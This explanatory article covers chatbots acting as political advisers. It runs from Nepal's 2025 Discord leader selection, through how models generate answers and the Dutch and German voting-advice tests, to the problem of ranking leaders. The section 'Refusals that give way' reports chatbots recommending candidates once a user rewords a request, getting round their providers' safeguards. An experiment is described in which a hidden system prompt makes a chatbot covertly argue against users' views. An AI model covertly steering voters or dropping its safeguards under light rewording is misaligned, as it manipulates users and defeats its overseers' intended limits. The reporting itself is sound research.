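# Chatbots as advisers on political leaders and votes

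## How chatbots came to be asked who should lead

A chatbot is a product built on a language model, a program that companies train on large amounts of text to produce likely and useful continuations. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most users want help with work, homework or household matters, but some also ask what a ballot measure would change, where a candidate stands on rents or, occasionally, which candidate to choose. An answer that names a party or candidate as the one to choose is a recommendation, whether or not the user supplied criteria.

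Voters have long had recommendations from newspapers, parties, unions and relatives. A chatbot's recommendation is unusual because it is given in private, responds to the user's own wording, can differ from one user to the next, and extends to contests that no newspaper covers. People easily confuse how good these answers are with how much they matter, as a case from Nepal shows.

### Nepal, September 2025

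On 4 September 2025 the Nepali government of K.P. Sharma Oli banned 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Four days later young people marched against the ban and corruption, and police fired live ammunition, killing 19. On 9 September mobs burned government buildings, Oli resigned, and by night only the army was in control, as the filmmaker Subina Shrestha recounts in Nieman Reports' *Nepal's Discord Revolution and the Press*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, puts the death toll of the unrest at 74.

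The protesters had brought down Nepal's government in two days and had nobody to put in its place. They met on Youths Against Corruption, a server (a group of chat rooms) on Discord, an app popular with video gamers. A little-known non-profit called Hami Nepal ("We are Nepal") ran the server. Hami Nepal's founder, a 36-year-old former DJ named Sudan Gurung, had used Discord and Instagram to mobilise the demonstrations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Young activists who toppled Nepal's government now picking new leaders* (2025).

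The known details of ChatGPT's role come from *Nepali protesters use ChatGPT to pick their new leader*, an article in The Times. Members of the forum asked the chatbot for possible interim leaders. Its list included Sagar Dhakal, an engineer with an Oxford degree; Sumana Shrestha, a former education minister; Balen Shah, a rapper and the mayor of Kathmandu; and Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice. Members then had it argue the pros and cons of various interim leaders. One user got the reply "If I were to pick, I would lean towards Sushila Karki", on the grounds that she seemed likely to command trust across different groups and could oversee reforms and fair elections. The same reply suggested Shah as a longer-term prime minister if he could build the political support.

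Another prompt compared Karki with Harka Sampang, the mayor of Dharan, and this time the chatbot gave a conditional answer. If Nepal needed a technocrat to stabilise the system, Karki might be the safer choice. If it wanted a symbolic turn to grassroots activism, Sampang could energise the young, though he might struggle with national problems. The reply that leaned towards Karki was a recommendation, while this one left the user to decide what kind of leader the country needed.

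The Times's article states that Hami Nepal chose Karki for the role, though its headline suggests that an artificial intelligence did. Charter 97's *The Times: The Leader Of Nepal's "Z Revolution" Was Chosen Using ChatGPT* (2025), a retelling on a Belarusian news site, says an artificial intelligence chose her. It also words ChatGPT's reply differently from The Times, probably because the quotation was translated into another language and back.

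The selection took place openly on Discord. One participant told BOOM, an Indian news site, that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening, that anyone who raised a hand got a chance to speak, and that polls ran during the discussion. The Nation (2025) reported that Karki beat four other short-listed candidates in the server's vote and that the server had 160,000 members. The membership figure does not show how many people voted. The electorate was whoever was on Discord that week, in a country where 55% of people use the internet daily. The moderators were anonymous and banned many users. One 17-year-old told The Times that they had removed him for disagreeing.

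Karki became prime minister by presidential appointment, not by the vote on the chat server, despite the title of Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*. The army consulted student leaders on the server, according to Semafor's *Student protesters choose anti-corruption crusader as Nepal's leader after toppling government* (2025). The army chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, and President Ram Chandra Poudel then held what Columbia Gorge News called intense negotiations, which included representatives of the protesters. Poudel appointed Karki on 12 September. Nepal's constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from public office, so he invoked exceptional powers under Article 61, according to International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025). On her recommendation, he dissolved parliament and set elections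 for 5 March 2026. Opponents challenged the dissolution in the Supreme Court.

No published account shows that ChatGPT decided the outcome. Its reply could have changed the result only if enough members saw it before they voted and it won Karki votes she would not otherwise have received. There is no evidence of either. Her success had other clear reasons. Her supporters cited her record as a judge who took on the corrupt, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal's 1st female prime minister in power* (2025), and two of the men on ChatGPT's list, Dhakal and Shah, publicly supported her. Shrestha's account of the Discord debate never mentions the chatbot. Karki herself said, as DW reported, "My name was brought from the streets." ChatGPT may still have helped some members sort through unfamiliar names or justify a choice they had already made, but a news report of a few replies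 is not enough evidence to show how a chatbot affects a group's decision.

Shah became prime minister after the March 2026 election (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). ChatGPT's remark about him now looks prescient, though many people on the server already wanted him in the permanent job. People kept consulting chatbots after the crisis. In May 2026, eKantipur's *Are the MPs who are asking AI to build the country right or wrong?* (2026) described a member of parliament who cited ChatGPT on whether developed countries tax imports of raw materials. The deputy speaker, Rubi Kumari Thakur, had turned to ChatGPT to defend herself in a row over the nomination of a chief justice. She posted a screenshot of text that tied a judge to a political party, drew heavy criticism and deleted it.

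### How a chatbot produces an answer

The two replies about Karki came from the same product within a few days, but only one named a favourite. This can happen without any malfunction, because every answer depends on several layers of text and training, and some of these change from one conversation to the next.

A chatbot's model is first trained on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token more likely. After repeating this over an enormous body of text, the model can plausibly continue a sentence about a Nepali judge, but training does not give it a table of candidates and their positions to look up. The training text also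 ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic warns in an update on its election safeguards that Claude will not automatically know about recent candidate announcements or election results.

A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering: given a question, it may produce three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on judgments of whole answers. In a common method, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their marks by giving each answer a score *r*, such that

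P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot's model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Automated ratings can replace human ones, for instance when another language model grades answers against written rules. Much of how a chatbot handles political questions comes from this stage, including whether it declines to choose, sets out both sides or names a favourite. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's efforts to train Claude for "political even-handedness", meaning it should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training will reward agreement as well.

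All of this happens before anyone uses the chatbot. When a user starts a conversation, the model first receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. A field experiment shows how much a system prompt can contain without users noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, they included an instruction in the system prompt to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the same service and interface without the instruction.

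Web search adds more recent information. The model writes a query, software fetches pages, and their text is added to what the model reads before it answers. Search does not run every time, so Anthropic tested whether its models would use it on more than 600 variants of questions about the US midterms. Search mattered a great deal for the Nepali forum. Without it, a model could have known from training about Karki's years as a judge, but not that Oli had resigned on Tuesday, unless the user mentioned it.

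Memory consists of notes about a user, kept from earlier conversations and supplied to the model in later ones. Because the notes are ordinary text, they can be moved between services. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used a chatbot to have it write a handoff document so that the new service could take over their preferences. If one user's notes mention trade union work and another's mention a small business, the model receives different text from each, even when both type the same question about a mayoral race.

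What remains is chance. At each position the model gives every candidate token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T).

Raising the temperature setting, *T*, makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it favours the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the answer so far reads "I would lean towards" and the scores for the next token, which are invented here, are 2 for Karki, 1 for Shah and 0 for Sampang. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If a thousand people sent the same question at a temperature of 1, about 665 would get an answer for Karki and 335 an answer for somebody else, but each person would see only one confident reply.

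The random draw also shapes the reasons a chatbot gives. Each token depends on those before it, so once "Karki" appears, the rest of the answer continues from that name. In the reply The Times quoted, the name came before the reasons. Many newer models write out some working before the visible answer, which moves the decisive draw earlier but does not remove it. A screenshot therefore shows only one sample, and finding out what a chatbot recommends requires asking the same question many times and counting how often each name comes up.

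### How many people ask

In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Los Angeles voter named Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, had asked Claude to find links to well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically. She wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman both advanced. Whether the advice was sound depended on which of them was in more danger of finishing behind Pratt, because a vote for a candidate already sure to advance would not help keep him out. By October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) described voters who used AI to research their ballots and even to decide how to vote.

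Anecdotes like these show that people ask chatbots who should lead, but not how many do. The best evidence on that so far comes from chatbot companies' own logs, especially Anthropic's data on Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from Andrew Hall's newsletter Free Systems, used Anthropic's data for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. That 3% is about three in every 20,000 US conversations, and it includes political advice of every kind, not just advice on votes.

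Those labels describe the form of an output, so at best they give a rough lower bound on influence. A comparison of two candidates counts as analysis even if it makes one of them look hopeless. April and May were also politically quiet months for most Americans, and in the same data the political share rises with elections. In eight states with a May primary, it rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% between the two months, while in 22 states that voted later it barely moved. Hall estimates the effect of a primary at about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Because eight states is a small group, Hall ran the same comparison on 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics did. The true effect may well be larger, because Google searches about primaries in those eight states had already climbed in April, the baseline month.

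As the midterms approached, Anthropic put elections and voting at about 0.51% of sampled consumer conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). On election day, 3 November, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, a tenfold rise within weeks, and about 10% touched on politics in a broad sense, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Hall's analysis had projected 0.7% for politics in the autumn, but that forecast covered conversations mainly about politics over a period that included many ordinary days, so it is not directly comparable with the 10% peak on election day. Its total also included Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which Anthropic (2026) groups with chat under "Claude conversations", while the 10% covers only the chat site.

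Estimates from other data also depend on definitions. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots between 2023 and 2025, several times the Claude figure for spring 2026. Zu counted any conversation with a message about public power or the business of governing, including a complaint to a benefits office. The conversations came from people who had agreed to release them, had tried a site for comparing models, or had published them through share links, and Zu warns against treating the results as estimates for all users. The sources do agree on how people use chatbots for politics. Zu's users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. Anthropic reported that in the week of the 2024 US election, users asked for analysis or explanation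 in about two-thirds of election-related conversations with Claude.

These percentages are shares of conversations, which can differ widely from shares of voters. Suppose 1,000 people each hold 100 conversations in the month before an election. If 300 of them ask about their ballot once, the logs show 300 political conversations in 100,000, or 0.3%, although 30% of the people have consulted a chatbot. If three enthusiasts ask 100 times each and nobody else asks, the logs show the same 0.3%. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot brought up basic income with 60% of the people assigned to it over eight weeks. Those people averaged only two or three such conversations each, while the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the topic reached most users but filled only a few percent of the conversations.

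The political share of Claude conversations does not directly show how many voters use chatbots for politics. Some users cannot or will not vote, many voters use a different chatbot or none, and people who use Claude for work add many conversations that lower the political share. That share can also fall while the number of political questions rises, if total use grows faster. Asking voters would be more direct. According to Hall's analysis, surveys find that about half of American adults use chatbots, but pollsters rarely ask whether they use them for politics.

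The averages also hide differences between contests. During the midterms, most users asked Claude for facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that in judicial races and on ballot measures, users were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Voters in those contests have the least information to check an answer against, and often the ballot doesn't even show party labels.

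## Matching a voter to a party or candidate

A chatbot can play a larger or smaller part in a voter's decision. It gives information when it explains who is standing, how to register or what a party proposes. It matches when it reports which parties or candidates come closest to the views a user has stated. It recommends outright when it names a choice for someone who has given no criteria. A match can also end in a recommendation if the chatbot tells the user to choose the closest party instead of showing how close each one comes.

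IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes how 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to name the one party to vote for "if I want the Netherlands to do well". Supporters of every party want that, so nothing in the question favours one party over another. The choice of party must therefore come from the model, its sources or random sampling.

ChatGPT sometimes treats matching as acceptable even when it won't recommend a vote. In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with it, and NPR printed parts of the conversation. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could "help investigate candidates according to criteria you choose". The user supplies only the criteria, though, and the chatbot supplies the rest, including where each candidate stands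 and often how much each issue counts in the result.

Chatbots make mistakes fairly often even when giving plain information. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, rated 29% of answers to general English-language questions about the US midterms as incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, and 12% as liable to materially mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. In October the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for a non-profit, found errors or outdated details in 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers on how to vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The rate was about one answer in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

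Stating a party's position on asylum leaves a chatbot more room for error than looking up a registration deadline, because it may have to piece the position together from manifestos, votes and speeches. In *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Summer reported that several popular chatbots gave BBC Wales's undercover voters inaccurate and confusing details when they asked how to vote in the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

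### How a voting advice application works

Since at least the mid-2000s, voters in several countries have been able to use questionnaires called voting advice applications, which match them to parties without a language model. The makers of an application choose a set of political statements and record where every party stands on each. The voter responds to the same statements, and a program uses a published rule to compute how close the voter is to each party. The Dutch applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask about 30 questions, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat began as a version of StemWijzer.

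*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas only inform users about where parties stand and which ones fit them, and do not give voting advice. Many users probably read the party at the top of the list as advice anyway. But the list also shows them the runner-up and the size of the gap, which a single name does not.

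The match itself is a matter of congruence: how closely a party's positions agree with a voter's, weighted by how much each issue matters to the voter. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, calculate it for a party *j* as

Congruence_j = −Σ_k w_k · |x_k − z_jk|

Here x_k is the voter's position on issue *k*, z_jk is the party's position on it, and w_k is the issue's importance to the voter. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. A party that agrees with the voter on every issue scores zero, and each disagreement lowers the score in proportion to the issue's importance.

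Take an invented voter and two invented parties, with positions on a scale from 1 to 11:

| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration (11 = restrict it) | 9 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Climate (11 = put growth first) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Taxes (11 = lower taxes, fewer services) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the voter rates the importance of immigration, climate and taxes at 5, 2 and 3. Party A scores −(5×2 + 2×1 + 3×0) = −12 and party B scores −(5×1 + 2×3 + 3×1) = −14, so A is the better match. If the voter instead rates them at 5, 1 and 1, A scores −11 and B scores −9, so B is the better match. The voter's opinions and the parties' positions are the same in both cases. In this example, B wins whenever the importance of immigration is greater than the importance of taxes plus twice that of climate. A chatbot that guesses the importance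 of an issue, because the user never mentioned it, can therefore change the result even if all its facts are correct.

The result also depends on the matching rule. Suppose a tool ignored distances and only checked whether the voter and party were on the same side of the midpoint, 6, or both exactly on it. Party A would then agree with this voter on all three issues and party B only on immigration, so A would be the better match under either set of weights. Neither rule is the correct one, but the makers of voting advice applications nearly always publish theirs, so critics can recalculate the results with another. If a chatbot follows a rule consistently, that rule isn't written down anywhere.

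### The Dutch test

According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of Dutch respondents aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Another 18.6% of the younger group thought they might. On 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of AI voting advice.

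Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) summarises how the authority used the statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build fictitious voter profiles, each fitted to the views of a particular party. The authority gave the profiles to four chatbots and asked for the three parties that suited each profile best. It then checked whether the chatbots recommended the party the profile was based on.

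The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in total. These figures conflict, because parliament then had 15 parties, which would make 3,000 profiles.

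In over 56% of cases, the chatbots named either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, first. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the overall figure into roughly 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, a tool that matched every profile to its own party would have named these two first in about 13% of cases.

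Among the other parties, the chatbots put the liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialists (SP) and the animal-rights party PvdD first much less often. They almost never put first the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the orthodox Protestant SGP or Denk, even when the profile matched one of those parties exactly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which progressive profiles mostly ended up with GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones with the PVV, while parties in the middle rarely came first.

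Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a party at the user's end of the political spectrum may be the statistically safe choice, and that chatbots can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues but not all. Both explanations are plausible. Fame probably also plays a part, since the two parties the chatbots recommended most were the ones forecasters expected to win the most seats. But fame can't fully explain the results, because the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less press coverage, surprisingly often.

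A profile that matches the Christian Democrats exactly should be the easiest case for a matching tool, because real voters hold mixtures of views that fit no party well. The failures on perfect profiles are therefore serious, even though the profiles are artificial. However, the 56% counts only cases where the chatbot ranked the right party first, so a user who reads all three suggestions would be somewhat better off than the figure implies.

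The authority asked voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers to stop their products from giving it. It said that products that still give such advice should meet the EU's strict requirements for high-risk AI.

### The German test

A year later, the results for one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, looked much better. Atkinson and Saproza used the German Longitudinal Election Study's survey from after the February 2025 federal election, keeping the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Each had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on three questions (lower taxes or more social services, easier or harder immigration, climate protection or economic growth) and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5.

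The researchers uploaded these answers in tables of about 20 voters at a time, leaving out age, education and political interest. In the prompt, they explained the scales and told the model to fill in, for every row, the one party that the voter *should* choose, without comment. No voter would ask a question this way, but the format makes thousands of answers comparable.

To judge the answers, Atkinson and Saproza applied the congruence formula to party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which country experts place parties on scales that match the three questions. They scored seven parties for each voter and called the highest-scoring one the expert model's choice, which stood in for a voting advice application's recommendation. They then compared the score of Gemini's choice with the scores of the party the person had voted for and of the expert model's choice.

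The party Gemini named was closer to the voter's views than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, the same party in just over a third, and a worse match in about 12%. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini named the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of voters.

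The gains were largest for the people who know least about parties. After adjusting for which party people had voted for, Atkinson and Saproza found that the predicted gain was 43% higher for respondents with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Voting advice applications tend to attract young, educated people who are already interested in politics. If people outside this group already use chatbots for things like recipes and homework, chatbots could reach and help voters whom the older tools mostly miss.

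The mistakes had a pattern, however. Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of the sample, whereas the expert model matched 19% with the party and just under 15% actually voted for it. Gemini hardly ever recommended Die Linke, the Left party (2% against 5% in the expert model), or the BSW, which split from Die Linke in 2024. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the expert model had matched with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the liberal FDP. Most of the voters it had matched with Die Linke were instead told to vote for the Social Democrats (SPD). Gemini's mistakes were mostly between parties on the same side of politics, though it also moved a sizeable group from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

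Chance explains only some of this. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole exercise, 85% of the voters got the same party as before and the other 15% got a different one by chance. The distribution across parties hardly changed. Since 32% of voters had missed their best match in the first run and only 15% changed party, at least 17% must have got the same party both times even though it was not their best match.

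### Why the two tests came out so differently

The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Atkinson and Saproza |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four chatbots, 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 |
| Voters | Invented, each fitted to one party | 6,022 survey respondents |
| Input | Statements from two voting tools | Three issues with importance ratings |
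| Answer requested | Top three parties | One party name |
| Benchmark | The party behind the profile | Actual vote and expert model |

Newer models are generally better, which may explain part of the gap. The German task was also easier. It covered three issues and seven parties, so a model needed a rough idea of 21 party positions, all on topics that newspapers cover regularly. A questionnaire with 30 statements and 15 parties involves 450 positions, many on details such as a particular tax or road. Van der Burgt thinks chatbots fail at distinguishing parties with similar positions, which matters less when there are only three broad scales.

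The choice of test voters may affect a chatbot's score as much as the choice of model. Suppose a chatbot finds the right party for 80% of the voters of four large parties and 10% of the voters of eleven small ones, and that the large parties have 70% of the electorate. If a tester uses equal numbers of profiles for all 15 parties, to see how fairly the chatbot treats small parties, it is right 29% of the time. If the tester uses a cross-section of voters, to see how often a typical user gets a good match, it is right 59% of the time. The Dutch design gave more weight to failures on small parties, a weakness Gemini also had in Germany, where it almost never matched voters with Die Linke or the BSW.

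The benchmarks also differ in strictness. Beating a person's actual vote on three issues is not very hard, because few people vote on exactly those three. Agreeing with the expert model is harder, and Gemini failed to do so for nearly a third of voters. The chatbots might have looked better in the Dutch authority's results if it had been able to compare them with voters' actual choices. Nobody has yet run the same model on the same voters while varying only the number of issues, so no one can say how much each difference contributes.

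In both countries' tests, a prominent far-right party got far more recommendations than the benchmark justified. Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible reasons. The AfD may appear more often in the training text. The model may place the CDU/CSU further towards the centre on immigration than the experts do, leaving the AfD as the nearest party for many voters. Or the model may follow a directional rule, under which voters prefer the party that pushes hardest for their side over the party whose position is closest to their own.

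The directional rule can be tried on the voter from the worked example. A standard version measures everyone's distance from the midpoint, multiplies the voter's by the party's, and adds up the results:

Score_j = Σ_k w_k · (x_k − 6) · (z_jk − 6)

With importance ratings of 5, 2 and 3, party A gets 19 points and party B gets 56, although A is the closer match by the congruence formula. Party B wins because it takes a much stronger position on immigration. A rule like this would send moderately restrictive voters to the AfD, but it should also send left-wing voters to Die Linke, and Gemini sent most of them to the SPD. A bias towards prominent parties fits the German pattern better, and so does a misjudgment of where the CDU/CSU stands. The study's results cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Asking the model to place each party on the three scales would be a simple way to check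 the second.

Giving the model the positions of parties or candidates, rather than relying on what it absorbed in training, would remove one source of error. Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers built Wahl.Chat for the 2025 German election. It draws on party manifestos, and Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it informs users when a party has no answer on a point. Matching a voter to a party would still require a rule for the weighting and the final comparison.

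### Whether agreement on three issues is enough

By the congruence measure, Die Linke and BSW voters stood to gain the most from Gemini's advice, about ten points more than comparable CDU/CSU voters. Many of them were probably voting on other issues, though they may have badly misjudged their own parties. Die Linke campaigned heavily on rents and the BSW opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, but the three questions cover neither subject. The measure therefore can't distinguish a voter who cares most about Ukraine from one who made a mistake about taxes.

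Adding one issue can change which party best matches a voter. If the invented voter has a fourth concern with an importance of 4, and party A is three steps away on it and party B one step, A's score falls from −12 to −24 and B's from −14 to −18, so B now wins. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that dozens of other considerations, including some unrelated to policy, could serve voters' interests. They fairly present the three-issue result as a proof of concept. Success on three well-known issues doesn't show that a model would succeed with thirty, although failure on three would make that unlikely.

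Voters reasonably care about things other than policy positions, such as whether a government would be competent or honest, and what their vote can achieve. The last of these mattered a good deal in the Dutch case because, as Al Jazeera reported, the other major parties had all ruled out supporting the PVV in power. A voter who agreed with the PVV on asylum might have got more of what they wanted from a party whose positions were slightly further from their own but which had a chance of governing. In Germany, some voters may share the AfD's views on immigration but refuse to vote for it because of what else it represents. Neither the expert model nor Gemini accounts for such reasons.

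A voter with little interest in politics, who would otherwise choose by habit or by a face on a poster, still learns something from a list of the parties closest to their views. Chatbots also have an advantage over fixed questionnaires, because a user can begin with rents, Ukraine or honesty, while the makers of a voting advice application decide in advance which issues count. The Dutch and German tests didn't capture this advantage, since the testers supplied the issues in both. Neither test included a real conversation, in which earlier messages and the user's apparent leanings may influence the answer.

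### Refusals that give way

Providers have tried to keep their chatbots from choosing a party or candidate for people. During the 2024 US election, OpenAI worked to ensure that ChatGPT did not recommend candidates, even when asked. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists among its aims monitoring for bias to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral. Anthropic wants Claude's answers to be comprehensive, accurate and balanced. Atkinson and Saproza describe the industry's approach as soft censorship, meaning that developers discourage an answer without blocking it. The models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed directly.

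Other tests found the same. When Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* put seven chatbots through political quizzes, all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 had guardrails that were easy to get round. In the later German study, however, a newer version of Gemini filled in thousands of party names in a table. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all recommended candidates to the campaign group Ekō before Brazil's 2026 elections, and that this breaks electoral law. Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed whom to vote for when pushed.

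Ordinary voters don't need any special skill to do this. The New York Times interviewed several of them for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in July 2026. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles Democrat whom Claude advised on the mayoral primary, first sent it a photograph of her ballot and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined to answer. When she asked instead for progressive groups and strategic help, it gave her voter guides, a description of every race and the advice on mayor.

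Chris Johnson, a 58-year-old registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT before Georgia's primary in May which candidate was the most libertarian. It didn't readily answer, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, who was running for governor. "I felt a bit lazy for not doing more," Johnson said, and he wasn't sure that everything was correct. He had some reason for doubt, because only people who have sat in a legislature have a voting history, which made it hard to compare Raffensperger with any rival who had not.

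In both cases, the second question differed from the first. Taylor had given no criteria when she sent the photograph, so a reply with a name would have been an outright recommendation. Once she mentioned progressive groups and her strategic aim, Claude was matching, which the companies want their products to be able to do. On that reading, the refusal worked as intended by getting her to state what she wanted. But Chris Johnson had given a criterion at the outset, and ChatGPT still hesitated until he gave it a more factual-looking way to apply it. Its refusal seems to have depended more on the wording than on the risk. Both voters ended up with one name, which the refusals were meant to prevent.

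Rewording a request also leaves the chatbot to make judgments that the user may not notice, such as which groups count as well-regarded progressives or whether a vote against a budget is libertarian. A refusal that can be overcome with one extra sentence stops only the users who accept it, whether they are careful or careless. Adam Johnson in West Virginia had accepted one before. He reminded ChatGPT that it had once told him it couldn't help with politics.

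### Filling in a whole ballot

American ballots suit this kind of help because they can run to dozens of contests, many with no questionnaire tool. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values. After narrowing the governor's race to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked how to vote strategically and settled on Becerra. The whole ballot took him less than half an hour. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, liked the process so much that he made a TikTok video urging others to try it.

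Others did more of the work themselves. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, photographed his ballot and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, then checked some of the links before filling it in. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 minutes for his previous ballot. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University who studies how AI persuades people, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then ran the picks past friends who followed local politics, and they endorsed his reasoning. Because Rand had supplied the video, the chatbot did not have to search for the candidates' positions or rely on its training data for them.

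These are a few satisfied people whom a newspaper found, and their confidence is weak evidence that the matches were right. None of them had an expert model to compare with. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist who ran the eight-week persuasion experiment, would prefer tools that draw on a checked database of candidates' positions. But he also asked what the alternative was, since most voters will not spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have sent them to a search engine instead, but chatbots have since become more accurate.

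In local races, candidates also often have no known position on an issue, a problem that tests with national parties hardly touch. In the West Virginia Senate race, Adam Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration. It listed several positions of the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, but had found much less from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. In the exchange that NPR published, it explained that it had avoided giving her generic Democratic positions without evidence. That is careful, but it leaves the comparison unfinished. In the congruence formula, leaving out an issue has the same effect as a gap of zero, so the candidate who has said the least appears to agree with the voter the most. Using the party's usual position instead avoids that distortion but hides any differences between the candidate and her party. The chatbot can also tell the voter that the position is unknown and show the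 match with and without that issue, though this answer takes longer to read than a single name.

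## Ranking and debating political leaders

Chris Johnson gave ChatGPT a criterion when he asked which candidate for governor was the most libertarian. If someone asks who the best leader in the race is, the chatbot has to choose a criterion before it can pick anyone.

### Where the criteria come from

A short argument shows why the resulting list can't simply be the facts in order:

1. A ranking needs criteria. To put one leader above another, an answer must rely on some respect in which the first is better.
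2. The criteria for a good leader are contested. People disagree about which qualities matter and how much each should count.
3. If the user states no criteria, they must come from somewhere else, such as the model's training, its system prompt or the web pages it has just read.
4. So a ranking without stated criteria imports the model's.

A ranking needs criteria, but a chatbot can produce something that looks like a ranking without them. It may pick a name at random and then write reasons to fit. The qualities it lists then did not determine the order, so the answer is arbitrary, which is hardly better than biased.

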